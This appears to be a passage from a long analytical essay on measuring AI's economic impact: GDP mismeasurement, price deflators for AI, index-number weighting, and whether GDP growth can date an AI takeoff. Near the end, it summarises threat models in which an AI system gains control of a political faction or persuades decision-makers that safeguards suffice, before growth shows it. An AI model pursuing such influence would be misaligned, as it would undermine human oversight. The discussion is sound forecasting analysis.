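The lag formula applies to anything that grows exponentially, so it carries over to AI unchanged, but Hill's repair carries over less well. Hyperinflation damaged the unit of account, and accountants could convert to another one. The price of a kilogram of rye bread in Berlin rose from 250 marks in January 1923 to 201 billion in November, but the product stayed the same. Automation can change the goods and who or what produces them, even when the currency is sound. If software drafts a contract that a lawyer used to draft, an accountant can't use the fee restated at last year's price level to tell whether the client got the same service.

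The substitutes also relied on something outside the disrupted economy. German firms could use the dollar as their unit because American prices were steady, Hanke and Kwok needed a London share price, and Cavallo could test his method in Chile. A technology that spreads through every large economy at once may leave no unaffected economy to use as a reference.

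## Checking what goes uncounted: free products and quality change

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) reports that US output per hour grew by 2.7% a year between 1947 and 1973 but by only 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, while firms were buying computers in large numbers. Growth picked up to 2.8% a year until 2004, then fell to 1.3% just as smartphones and social media spread. Either the new technology raised output less than people assumed, or the statistics left out much of what it produced.

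### What GDP leaves out

National accountants value output at market prices, so a service without a price adds nothing directly to measured household consumption. A free search engine sells advertising, but they count that advertising as a cost of producing whatever the advertiser sells. Advertising revenue is also a poor guide to a page's value, because advertisers pay for the number of people who look at the page, regardless of how much it helps them.

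A bundled product can lower GDP while making consumers better off. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who used to buy a phone and a camera, and now buys a phone with a built-in camera for the price of the old phone. This person has saved the cost of a camera and lost nothing, yet measured spending falls. Real GDP falls too unless statisticians treat the new phone as a better product.

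GDP also excludes most unpaid work at home. Margaret Reid proposed in 1934 that housework is productive if the family could pay someone else to do it. GDP includes a hired cook's wages but not a parent's cooking. *AI Dark Output*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites an official British estimate that household production is equivalent to 63.1% of measured GDP. When a family takes over a task it used to pay a professional to do, GDP falls even if the family does it equally well.

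Accountants also long treated research as a running cost. The United States began counting it as investment in 2013. According to SemiAnalysis, this change added about $3.6 trillion to total measured output for the 1990s but hardly changed the growth rate, because the addition was spread evenly over the decade. GDP still leaves out most of what firms spend on retraining staff and reorganising work. This omission matters more as such spending grows. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, defines intangible investment broadly to include organisation and brands. On that definition, it grew by 5.5% a year in real terms from 2020 to 2025, compared with 3.2% for tangible investment, according to Channels TV's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026).

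### Pricing a better product

William Nordhaus showed in 1996 how large the error from quality change can be. He tracked the price of a fixed amount of light, while conventional indexes tracked the prices of candles, lamps and fuels. He found that the conventional method had overstated the rise in the price of lighting since 1800 by a factor of roughly 900 to 1,600, or more than 3.5% a year. Each switch to a new technology made light much cheaper, and the indexes left out most of that price drop. Light is unusually easy to check, though, because physicists can measure it in a unit that has not changed.

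Most products have several characteristics that matter. Hedonic adjustment estimates what buyers pay for each of them, using a regression such as

log price = constant + β × quality + month effect

In a regression of price on product characteristics and month, the month effects give the price change at constant quality. Suppose a $1,000 computer stays on sale at the same price while a new one, twice as fast, also sells for $1,000. A matched-model index, which compares each model only with itself, records no change. If the regression shows that doubling speed normally raises the price by 60%, the new computer's $1,000 price is equivalent to $625 for the old quality, a fall of 37.5%. The method requires a stable list of characteristics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics didn't apply it to smartphones until 2018, partly because the relevant features kept changing.

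The Boskin Commission, a group of economists appointed by the US Senate, estimated in 1996 that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.6 points to new products and quality change, and most of the rest to shoppers switching to cheaper goods and shops. Syverson notes that the government had adopted many of the commission's recommendations by 2004.

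### Paying people to give up Facebook

Hedonic adjustment doesn't help with a product that has no price. GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, instead asks how much money would compensate people for losing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied it to Facebook as follows:

1. They recruited 2,885 American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017 through an online panel.
2. They offered each person a single choice, between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $1,000.
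3. They told participants that they would carry out the choice for one person in every 200 and check that anyone paid to leave stayed off the site. This gave people a reason to answer honestly.
4. They fitted a curve to the answers. The median user would give up Facebook for $42.17 a month (95% confidence interval $32.53 to $54.47), or $506 a year.
5. They extrapolated to the payment at which nobody would keep Facebook, about $2,792 a year in 2017 dollars, and used it as the price in 2003, before Facebook existed.
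6. They treated the drop from that price to $506 as the benefit of Facebook's arrival. Assuming a straight demand line and 202 million users, the gain is ½ × ($2,792 − $506) × 202 million, or $231 billion.

This adds 0.11 percentage points a year to growth between 2003 and 2017. A simpler version, which just adds $506 per user to national income in 2017, gives 0.05 points.

The extrapolation in step 5 is the weakest part. A rule of thumb from a study of breakfast cereal would cut the gain to about $51 billion, while including the most extreme offers in the regression raises it to $1,013 billion. Separate valuations also can't simply be added, since people who also use Instagram value Facebook less. And someone who quits while their friends stay loses touch with them, so the payment they require to quit doesn't measure what users would lose if the whole network closed.

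The researchers also ran an experiment on smartphone cameras in a Dutch university laboratory, asking people how much they would need to be paid to have their camera sealed for a month. They estimate that smartphone improvements add about 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth, far more than Facebook adds. However, the participants were not a representative sample of any country.

### Could missing output explain the slowdown?

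An omission from the statistics can explain a slowdown in measured growth only if the omission gets larger. If statisticians had missed 0.6 points of growth every year before and after 2004, true growth would still have fallen by 1.5 points.

In a 2017 study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be missing from GDP to explain the productivity slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. He then made four checks.

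Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with comparable data. If uncounted digital products were responsible, the slowdown should have been larger where people used or produced more of them. But the size of the slowdown was unrelated to either the share of households with broadband or digital industries' share of output.

He then collected estimates of what people gained from the internet beyond what they paid for it. Most were between $17 billion and $132 billion for 2015. The largest, which valued people's time online at their full after-tax wage, implied a gain of $842 billion since 2004, less than a third of the missing output.

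The third check covered the industries that make digital products and services. Their measured real value added grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015. It would have had to grow nearly fivefold to account for all the missing output.

Finally, if firms pay staff to make free products, measured national income should exceed measured national product. It did exceed it, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

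Syverson didn't consider any of these checks decisive alone, but together they make it hard to attribute most of the slowdown to mismeasurement. The GDP-B result for Facebook supports this conclusion, since it accounts for at most 7% of the 1.5-point fall. If a representative sample confirmed that the smartphone estimate holds for the whole United States, it would account for about two-fifths of the fall and seriously challenge Syverson's conclusion, though cameras were also improving quickly before 2004.

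### Investment that looks like waste

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes an error in measured productivity that changes direction over time. For example, a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It buys new software and has ten workers spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm gave up those ten units to make an investment. The next year all 100 workers are back in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, but much of that rise only reverses the earlier error, and part of the rest is a return on the unrecorded investment.

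Official growth is therefore too low while firms build up this intangible capital and too high when they benefit from it. Adjusting for the intangibles tied to computer hardware and software raises the level of US total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by 15.9% at the end of 2017. Syverson could accept this figure and still reject mismeasurement as the main cause of the slowdown, because the adjustment accumulated over decades and only its growth after 2004 could help explain the slowdown.

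Brynjolfsson has applied the theory to AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the ten-year average, and took it as a sign that firms had begun to benefit from their investment. The article also cautions that the data are noisy and that spending on data centres may have raised GDP directly. The J-curve is hard to test from productivity figures alone because it fits both slow growth, when firms are investing, and fast growth, when the investment pays off. A test needs a separate measure of the intangible investment. If Brynjolfsson is right about the timing, the theory implies that official figures now overstate productivity growth, or soon will.

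### AI in the national accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, makes AI more visible by giving it its own subcategory within computer software, and puts data and databases in a separate category (Strassner, *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*). Some respondents to a UN Statistics Division consultation warned that AI would be difficult to separate from other software in practice.

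The new subcategory should show how much firms invest in AI, but not what AI changes elsewhere. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares the problem to the arrival of steam power. Input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Measuring that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

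Deflators are one of the gaps they identify. AI services can improve a great deal without a change in price, and sellers can use AI to charge each customer a different price, which makes an average price hard to define. Many countries also value public services at cost, so a benefits office that uses AI to do the same work for less money can appear to produce less.

Inputs also cross borders. A company in one country may use a model trained in a second and run in a third, so statisticians can't easily tell where the investment took place or who depends on whom. Coyle and Poquiz recommend international input-output tables detailed enough to trace these flows and the energy involved.

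They worry most about changes in how people work. If a newspaper uses AI to write routine articles, its remaining journalists keep the same occupational code while their work shifts from writing to checking. Business surveys usually ask whether a firm uses AI, but not how much or for what. In two British surveys from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing it. A firm that occasionally queries a chatbot counts the same in that figure as one that has fully automated a department.

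Coyle and Poquiz therefore propose measuring tasks and outcomes. Labour force surveys would record which tasks people do, how long each takes and what technology they use, and firms would report how long a process takes from start to finish. Health and education statistics would include results, such as diagnostic accuracy, as well as the number of appointments or lessons. These measures would capture changes that sales figures miss, but they need a baseline, because a time-use survey that begins after AI has taken over a task can't show how long the task used to take.

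### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

A deflator for AI has to hold performance constant, and estimates of how fast the price then falls vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given test score and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found smaller falls of 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because it measured the cost of running an entire test. Developers often charge less per token (the small unit of text by which they bill) for newer models, but these models use many more tokens to reach an answer. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

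*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index closer to an official one, covering a wide range of models sold from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index fell by only 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and most of the improvement came from new ones. The paper's main hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. The data weren't enough to establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

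Suppose spending on AI services doubles in a year. Measured growth in real output then depends on the deflator:

| Deflator | Price change in a year | Measured growth in AI output |
|---|---|---|
| No price change | none | 100% |
| Zhu, matched models | −7% | 115% |
| Zhu, hedonic | −40% | 233% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | fivefold fall | 900% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | tenfold fall | 1,900% |
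| Epoch AI, GPT-4's science score | 40-fold fall | 7,900% |

Spending is the same in every row. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that quality-adjusted AI production in the United States grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, with better algorithms the largest contributor. This is a reasonable measure of how much more AI work the country could do, but it doesn't imply that users were twenty times better off. A fall in the price of a fixed level of performance shows how quickly an old task becomes affordable, but a deflator for the whole industry has to cover everything customers bought, including expensive new models. Zhu's index comes closer to that, but it uses list prices and mostly lacks data on how much of each model customers bought. In a small sample with such data, weighting by use made the measured fall in prices considerably steeper.

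The hedonic result also depends on which benchmarks are used. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose scores showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. The ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998). But under one way of handling measurement error, the estimated annual price decline shrank from 59% to 32%, because the index uses the distances between models as well as their order.

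### Is most AI output invisible?

SemiAnalysis argues that "dark output", the value AI creates that official statistics miss or distort, could become the majority of economic activity. It identifies tasks that current AI could substantially augment or automate, tied to about $1.5 trillion of American labour costs. It cautions that this figure measures labour exposed to AI, not missing output, and that most of its evidence shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

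In one of its main examples, SemiAnalysis wrongly concludes that GDP falls by $9,990 when a firm stops buying a $10,000 personnel service and does the work itself with $10 of AI. GDP counts only final products, and this service was an input. The supplier loses $10,000 of revenue, the buyer's profit rises by $9,990 and the AI company earns $10. GDP doesn't change if the buyer's own product sells as before.

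The argument works better for households. If someone uses AI to write a will for $0.50 instead of paying a lawyer $150, a price index based on lawyers' fees won't record the saving, and real consumption of legal services will seem to fall. For work that AI takes over, the consumption missed is roughly limited to what households used to pay. Even the full $1.5 trillion is about 5% of American GDP, and much of that labour serves businesses. SemiAnalysis expects work that nobody would have paid for before to matter more in the long run. But such work is worth less than its old price, or people would already have bought it. A literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2 may be worth $50 to the person requesting it.

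Syverson's second check, which compares the supposed gap with what users say they gain, can also be applied to AI. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to Americans in 2024 beyond what they paid, or about 0.3% of GDP. They based this on asking people how much money they would accept to give it up for a month. Korinek and McKelvey put the AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, so missing output of $1.5 trillion would require uncounted benefits worth six times the sector's output. The statistics also omit some costs, such as the cyber risk and loss of privacy that Brookings' *Counting AI* describes. The evidence so far supports a modest undercount, concentrated in what households do with cheap or free AI.

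Two of Syverson's checks will become less reliable if AI takes over more work. In his income check, he looks for wages paid to people who make free products, but an AI system that makes them earns no wages. In his industry check, he assumes that the missing output comes from digital companies, but much of AI's output arises inside the firms and homes that use it. The comparison between countries should remain more reliable, as long as some of them adopt AI much later than others.

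## Checking the weights: real GDP under rapid automation

Even with a perfect deflator for every product, statisticians would have to combine thousands of products into one growth rate. They weight each product by its price, so they must choose which year's prices to use. The choice hardly matters while relative prices are stable. But when one technology becomes much cheaper than everything else, the same production data can show growth of about 30% or about 1,000%, depending on the year chosen.

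### One economy, several growth rates

Suppose an economy makes only computing and other goods:

| | Old price | Old quantity | New price | New quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Other goods | 1 | 90 | 1 | 99 |

Total spending rises from 100 to 119. To find out how much real output has grown, a statistician can use any of these quantity indices:

- The Laspeyres index values both years' quantities at the old prices: (1,000 × 1 + 99 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 90 × 1) = 10.99.
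- The Paasche index values them at the new prices: (1,000 × 0.02 + 99 × 1) / (10 × 0.02 + 90 × 1) = 1.32.
- The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two: √(10.99 × 1.32) = 3.81.
- A chained index applies one of these formulas to each short period in turn and multiplies the results.

If the change takes ten years at steady percentage rates, chaining ten annual Fisher steps gives growth of about 2.0-fold, well below the 3.8-fold from a single step. The single step gives a higher figure because its Laspeyres index values all 990 extra units of computing at the original price of 1, although buyers paid far less for most of them. Chaining values each year's extra units at roughly that year's prices.

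These answers are all arithmetically correct. *Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* treats the Laspeyres and Paasche figures as the limits for any economically meaningful index. Those limits are somewhat useful when they are 3% and 4%, but here they are so far apart that they rule out very little.

Over short periods, a chained index grows at approximately the average of the products' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. The San Francisco Fed (2002) illustrates this with an economy where half of spending goes to computers and half to oranges. If computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays the same, chained GDP grows by 5% every year. If GDP were measured at fixed prices, its growth would start at 5% and rise towards 10% as computers came to dominate the total.

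### Soviet growth at early and late prices

The Laspeyres index exceeds the Paasche index whenever output grows fastest in the products whose relative prices fall most. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who analysed it in Soviet industrial statistics. Ofer explains in *Index Number Relativity* that the first Five-Year Plans turned a mainly agricultural economy towards heavy industry, and that mass production made machinery cheap relative to food and light manufactures.

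Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, collected the competing estimates. Two American economists, Abram Bergson and Richard Moorsteen, had each recalculated Soviet output at more than one set of prices:

| Output in 1937 (1928 = 1) | At 1928 prices | At 1937 prices | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP (Bergson) | 2.75 | 1.62 | 2.11 |
| Civilian machinery (Moorsteen) | 17.9 | 8.9 | 12.6 |

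Bergson's figures imply annual growth of 11.9% or 5.5%. At the higher rate, Soviet planning looks like an economic miracle, while the lower rate is fast but has many parallels. Ofer cites slightly smaller multiples from Bergson, 2.65 and 1.54, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

Tractors and motor vehicles account for much of the difference in machinery. Their prices fell by more than half between 1928 and 1937, while their share of machinery output rose from 1% to 37% by value. Calculations at 1928 prices value all those tractors at what one cost when the country made very few.

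The Soviet government's figure for national income was higher still, at 3.86 times the 1928 level. *Tea Leaves and Productivity* (Rosefielde 2003) puts the official growth rate at 16.7% a year, 4.8 points above Bergson's rate at early prices. The official series also used early prices, those of 1926/27, so different weights can't explain the gap. Harrison attributes much of the exaggeration to products that didn't exist in 1926/27. Factories priced these at their cost in the first months of production, when volumes were small and inflation had already raised all costs. They then kept that price in the statistics as the products became cheap to make, which gave managers an easy way to meet output targets set in roubles.

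Many critics of Soviet statistics trusted whichever estimate was lowest, and Harrison warns against doing so. Machinery prices were generally falling before the war, so new machines did not enter the statistics at inflated prices. After correction for small workshops missing from the 1928 figure, the official machinery index rose 10.2-fold, less than Moorsteen's Fisher estimate.

The choice of prices made little difference once the rapid restructuring was over. Bergson's estimates show growth of 50% from 1937 to 1950 at 1937 prices and 45% at 1950 prices. Chaining sometimes gave a higher figure. Moorsteen's data imply that machinery output rose 33-fold from 1928 to 1955 when a Fisher index compares the two years directly, and 43-fold when the index is chained through 1937.

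### Why the United States gave up fixed prices

Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculated real GDP at the prices of a single base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, shows how badly computers had damaged this method by calculating growth in 1998 at four different sets of prices:

| Prices used | Real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
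| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Computing power was expensive in 1970, so at 1970 prices the ordinary computers sold in 1998 count as an enormous addition to output. This distortion grew after BEA adopted hedonic price indices in the mid-1980s, which accounted for how quickly computers were improving. BEA had been moving the base year forward every five years, but each move lowered estimates of recent growth by a predictable amount and made the estimates for earlier decades worse. In 1996 it switched to chained Fisher indices, which give the same growth rates whatever the base year.

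But the components of chained real GDP don't add up to the total. Real GDP grew by 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP would wrongly imply that everything else grew by only 2.1% a year and that computers supplied 1.7 points of growth. Whelan's correct calculation gives 3.2% for everything else and 0.6 points for computers, even though computer output was growing by 60% a year.

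Ratios of real series mislead in the same way. Real investment in information-processing equipment rose from 7% to 50% of real equipment investment between 1970 and 1998, but its share of current-dollar equipment spending rose only from 22% to 34%. Current-dollar spending is therefore a better measure of AI's share of the economy, and the contributions that BEA publishes for each major category are a better measure of AI's effect on growth.

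Chaining also requires steps short enough that relative prices don't change much within each one. BEA has warned that a chained Laspeyres index can still be biased when relative prices move very sharply, as they did in the energy crisis of the 1970s. AI could cause much sharper movements. Suppose an economy spends $99 on other goods in both years, while spending on AI services doubles from $1 to $2 and the quantity of those services grows 20-fold, slightly less than the quality-adjusted growth that Korinek and McKelvey estimated for 2024 and 2025. A single annual Fisher step gives real growth of 10.1%. Four quarterly steps, with AI growing at a steady rate through the year, give 4.7%. The 5.4-point gap comes entirely from the length of the steps, but an economist could mistake it for the start of explosive growth.

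### When growth means people are better off

Chaining removes the arbitrary base year, but the economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that a more basic problem remains. He starts from the weighted average behind chained growth:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is its share of spending. This average measures welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic. Preferences are homothetic if scaling up two baskets equally never changes which one a person prefers, so someone who prefers basket x to basket y also prefers ten of x to ten of y. People with the same homothetic preferences divide their budgets between goods in the same proportions, however rich they are.

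The proof is short. Such preferences can be described by a utility function U that doubles when every quantity doubles. Write Uᵢ for the extra utility from one more unit of good i, and xᵢ for its quantity. A standard theorem of Euler's then gives U = U₁x₁ + … + Uₙxₙ. Buyers adjust their purchases until prices are proportional to the Uᵢ, so the spending share of good i is Uᵢxᵢ/U. Putting these shares into the growth formula gives

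g = (U₁x₁g₁ + … + Uₙxₙgₙ) / U

which is exactly the growth rate of U. Real growth then always means that people are better off, and the order in which goods become abundant makes no difference.

Real people don't have such preferences. A billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on basic food than a hungry person does. Measured growth can therefore depend on the order in which quantities grow, even if the final quantities are the same. Suppose two goods each start with half of all spending, and each grows by 10% in a different year. If good A grows first and its abundance raises good B's share to 60%, growth is 5% and then 6%, or 11.3% in total. If B grows first and the shares stay the same, growth is 5% in both years, or 10.25% in total.

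Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well when we compare countries at one time, nearby years, or distant periods in one country's history. But he argues that we can't infer from these comparisons whether, among the technological futures now possible, the one with faster GDP growth would be better.

### How a new good can lower growth

In Trammell's first example, an economy produces only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets. Once their quantity is no longer negligible, it grows by 1% a year. Each good gives a limited amount of satisfaction, however much of it people consume:

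u(c) = ū + (c + k)^(1−θ) / (1−θ), with θ > 1

The constant ū is the upper limit, and k makes utility zero at zero consumption. Total utility is the sum for the two goods.

As food becomes plentiful, each extra meal is worth less. Quartets remain scarce for longer, so people spend a growing share of their money on them. If θ = 2 and both goods are already plentiful, the ratio of spending on quartets to spending on food doubles about every 18 years. GDP growth is 3% when spending is split equally, 1.8% when quartets take 80% of it, and approaches 1% in the long run. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have the quartets as well.

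If quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall further. The economy would have the same food as if nobody had ever invented quartets, but its measured GDP would be lower. A survey such as GDP-B could capture what people gain from a new good when it first appears, but it wouldn't remove this problem, which would exist even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly.

New goods don't always grow slowly. Computers were new in the twentieth century and grew much faster than musical performances. Trammell gives two reasons why adding variety could still slow growth. A fixed number of researchers might raise productivity by 5% a year in one good, but by only 1% a year in each of five. And if producers learn mainly by making things, a new good made in small quantities may improve slowly at first. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows how often the effect would be large. Trammell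 doesn't offer a probability distribution over future technologies, so his claim that GDP and prosperity are weakly correlated across them remains a judgment.

### Exploding output with constant growth

In Trammell's second, more extreme model, the output of every good eventually becomes infinite, yet GDP growth never changes. He compares this to publishing. Anyone can now download as many copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

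The model has infinitely many goods, each numbered by the date n on which it becomes free. Before that date, the price of good n at time t is n − t, so a good two years from becoming free costs twice as much as one a year away. Consuming x units of any good gives utility 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. Everyone has a budget of ¼.

A good that will become free in i years has a price of i. Consumers divide their budget so that the last unit of money spent on each good adds the same utility. They therefore buy −ln(i) units of each good that is less than a year from becoming free, and none of the others. Their spending totals ¼.

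A good's contribution to GDP growth is its share of spending multiplied by its growth rate. Because the goods form a continuous line, the share in the table is a density, which adds up to 1 over the whole year's worth of goods:

| Years until free (i) | Quantity bought, −ln(i) | Annual growth rate, −1/(i ln i) | Spending share, −4i ln(i) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 400% |
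| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 14,476% | 0.03 | 400% |

In Trammell's example, as a good approaches the date when it becomes free, its growth rate rises without limit, but its share of spending shrinks at exactly the same pace, so GDP grows by 400% a year forever. The 400% comes from the units Trammell chose and isn't a forecast. Under other assumptions GDP growth would rise or fall, but the rising growth rates and shrinking spending shares would still work against each other.

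Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for so long. If he is right, a smooth GDP curve is poor evidence that technology has advanced smoothly.

### Robots that build robots

Trammell also sets out a powerful argument on the other side. Suppose an economy has K robots that can make everything, including more robots, and that each can build A robots a year, or consumer goods of equal value. Total output is AK. If the economy saves a fraction s of this and invests it in new robots, it adds sAK robots a year, so

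growth rate = sAK / K = sA

If a fraction d of the robots wears out each year, growth is sA − d. With A = 2, s = 0.25 and d = 0.1, for example, output grows by 40% a year without new inventions. If technology also raises A, growth accelerates.

Trammell uses biology to estimate how high a value of A is physically possible. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, given enough resources, and he expects robots with specialised supply chains to do better. Octopuses couldn't sustain that rate for long because they would run out of food, and robots would need metals, energy and space. But even a tiny fraction of that rate would be extraordinary economic growth.

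He also considers the related argument that if machines can do everything people do 100 times faster, the next thousand years of inventions and social changes could arrive within ten. However, some research steps must happen one after another, and machines might introduce new goods so quickly that measured growth slows. The formula sA also gives GDP growth only if preferences are homothetic, or if people keep wanting more of the same goods.

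If everything is automated, Trammell's middle 50% range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human contact, permanently keeps growth below ten times today's rate. Adding the slowest quarter of the remaining cases, he gets a 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2 chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate.

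### Can GDP show when AI takes off?

Takeoff is AI forecasters' term for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The start and end of a takeoff are hard to identify, so Paul Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, proposed a test based on output. Under this test, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth averaging about 19% a year. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrived.

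*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total output. Once AI's share was large enough to matter, output might double within a year. A reply to the post works through an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's growth from almost nothing to equal human output nearly doubled the economy, and ordinary growth supplied the rest. Takeoff in this example is therefore slow by Christiano's test.

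This result assumes that AI output triples every year. If it quadruples every year instead, and human output grows by 3%, the economy grows only about 1.7-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test. A modest difference in the growth of AI output can change the classification. Estimates of how quickly AI prices are falling can't establish which growth rate to use, because the calculation requires AI output to be measured in units of the human work it replaces.

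In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo rejected the test for a different reason. He wanted to know when people would reach a point of no return, after which they could do little to reduce the risks from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return may result from different AI capabilities, and may follow them after different delays, so anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why.

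He sketched several ways in which the point of no return could come first. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, along with new factories and products. But one very capable system might be enough to gain control of a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI system might only need to persuade decision-makers that existing safeguards were adequate, as some people would already be telling them. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so the technology would exist but not show up in sales figures.

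Christiano's test could also classify a sudden takeoff as slow. Kokotajlo imagined a human-level system that costs $10,000 an hour to run and quickly gains decisive influence, while high costs and regulation keep economic growth gradual enough that the economy later passes the test for a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo preferred to judge speed by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there had been smaller failures to learn from and whether many groups had advanced AI.

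Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output seemed to be on its long-established trend and did not clearly accelerate until around 1850. Comments on the essay dispute whether growth before 1700 was already unusually fast, which is hard to resolve because estimates of output that far back are rough. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and his argument doesn't depend on it. GDP growth and a loss of control have different causes and delays, so GDP is an unreliable way to date a loss of control, though this doesn't show that the loss would come before GDP accelerated.

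In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, John Wentworth argued that real GDP uses fairly recent prices, so a product that has become very cheap counts for very little. Growth curves therefore mostly show progress in the goods that technology has changed least, and their smoothness is weak evidence that AI will advance smoothly. According to his *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), electronics account for almost all growth since 1984 at 1984 prices, but at 2024 prices, the electronics made before about 2004 were worth almost nothing.

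A reply to Wentworth points out that statisticians introduced chain weighting to deal with this problem. In the computing example at the start of this section, Wentworth's description fits the Paasche figure of 1.3, while annual chaining gives 2.0. A chained index weights a new technology's early growth by the high prices people paid at the time. So Wentworth overstated how much official American figures leave out, but his main conclusion still holds. In Trammell's second model, which uses chained growth throughout, one good after another becomes free and the GDP curve doesn't show it.

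Regulation could weaken the connection further. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* notes that governments may keep capable AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. In the post's example of computers replacing typists, counts of typists and the hours they worked would have shown the change better than GDP.

### What real GDP can still answer

Real GDP is most reliable when the periods being compared have much the same goods at similar relative prices. That is usually true from one quarter to the next, so GDP should still show recessions caused by falling employment or a financial crisis. It should also remain useful for comparing countries in the same year, provided that their people can buy broadly the same goods and statisticians value those goods at common prices.

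Readers can check how much measured growth depends on the weights by calculating it at both old and new prices. Soviet growth from 1928 to 1937 was 175% at old prices and 62% at new prices, while from 1937 to 1950 it was 50% and 45%. It helps to compare decades as well as single years, because a small annual gap can become large. In the string-quartet economy, with θ = 2, both goods plentiful and spending equally divided, output grows 3.0% over the next year at old prices and 2.9% at new prices. Over 50 years, it grows 6.6-fold at old prices and 1.8-fold at new prices.

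If GDP growth jumps to 20%, analysts should first examine where the growth comes from. A small sector with a rapidly falling deflator could produce much of it, as in the example where AI services made up only 1% to 2% of spending. Growth spread across most of what people buy is strong evidence that production has accelerated. Growth that stays near 2% is much weaker evidence that little has changed, because new goods, fixed resources and slow adoption could all keep it there.

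Trammell tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a measure of how quickly life seems to be changing, if people's attention roughly follows their spending. He would measure the physical scale of the economy by energy use, and welfare by an index that combines interest rates with the value people place on staying alive.

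## Reading capital shares, interest rates, employment and share prices

If real GDP can keep growing at about 2% a year while production changes completely, anyone watching for transformative AI needs other indicators. Economists have suggested long-term interest rates, jobs, wages and the share of income that goes to capital. Investors look at share prices. Each is useful only with a theory of how automation would affect it, and for most of them, theories differ on the direction of the effect.

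### Nordhaus's six tests

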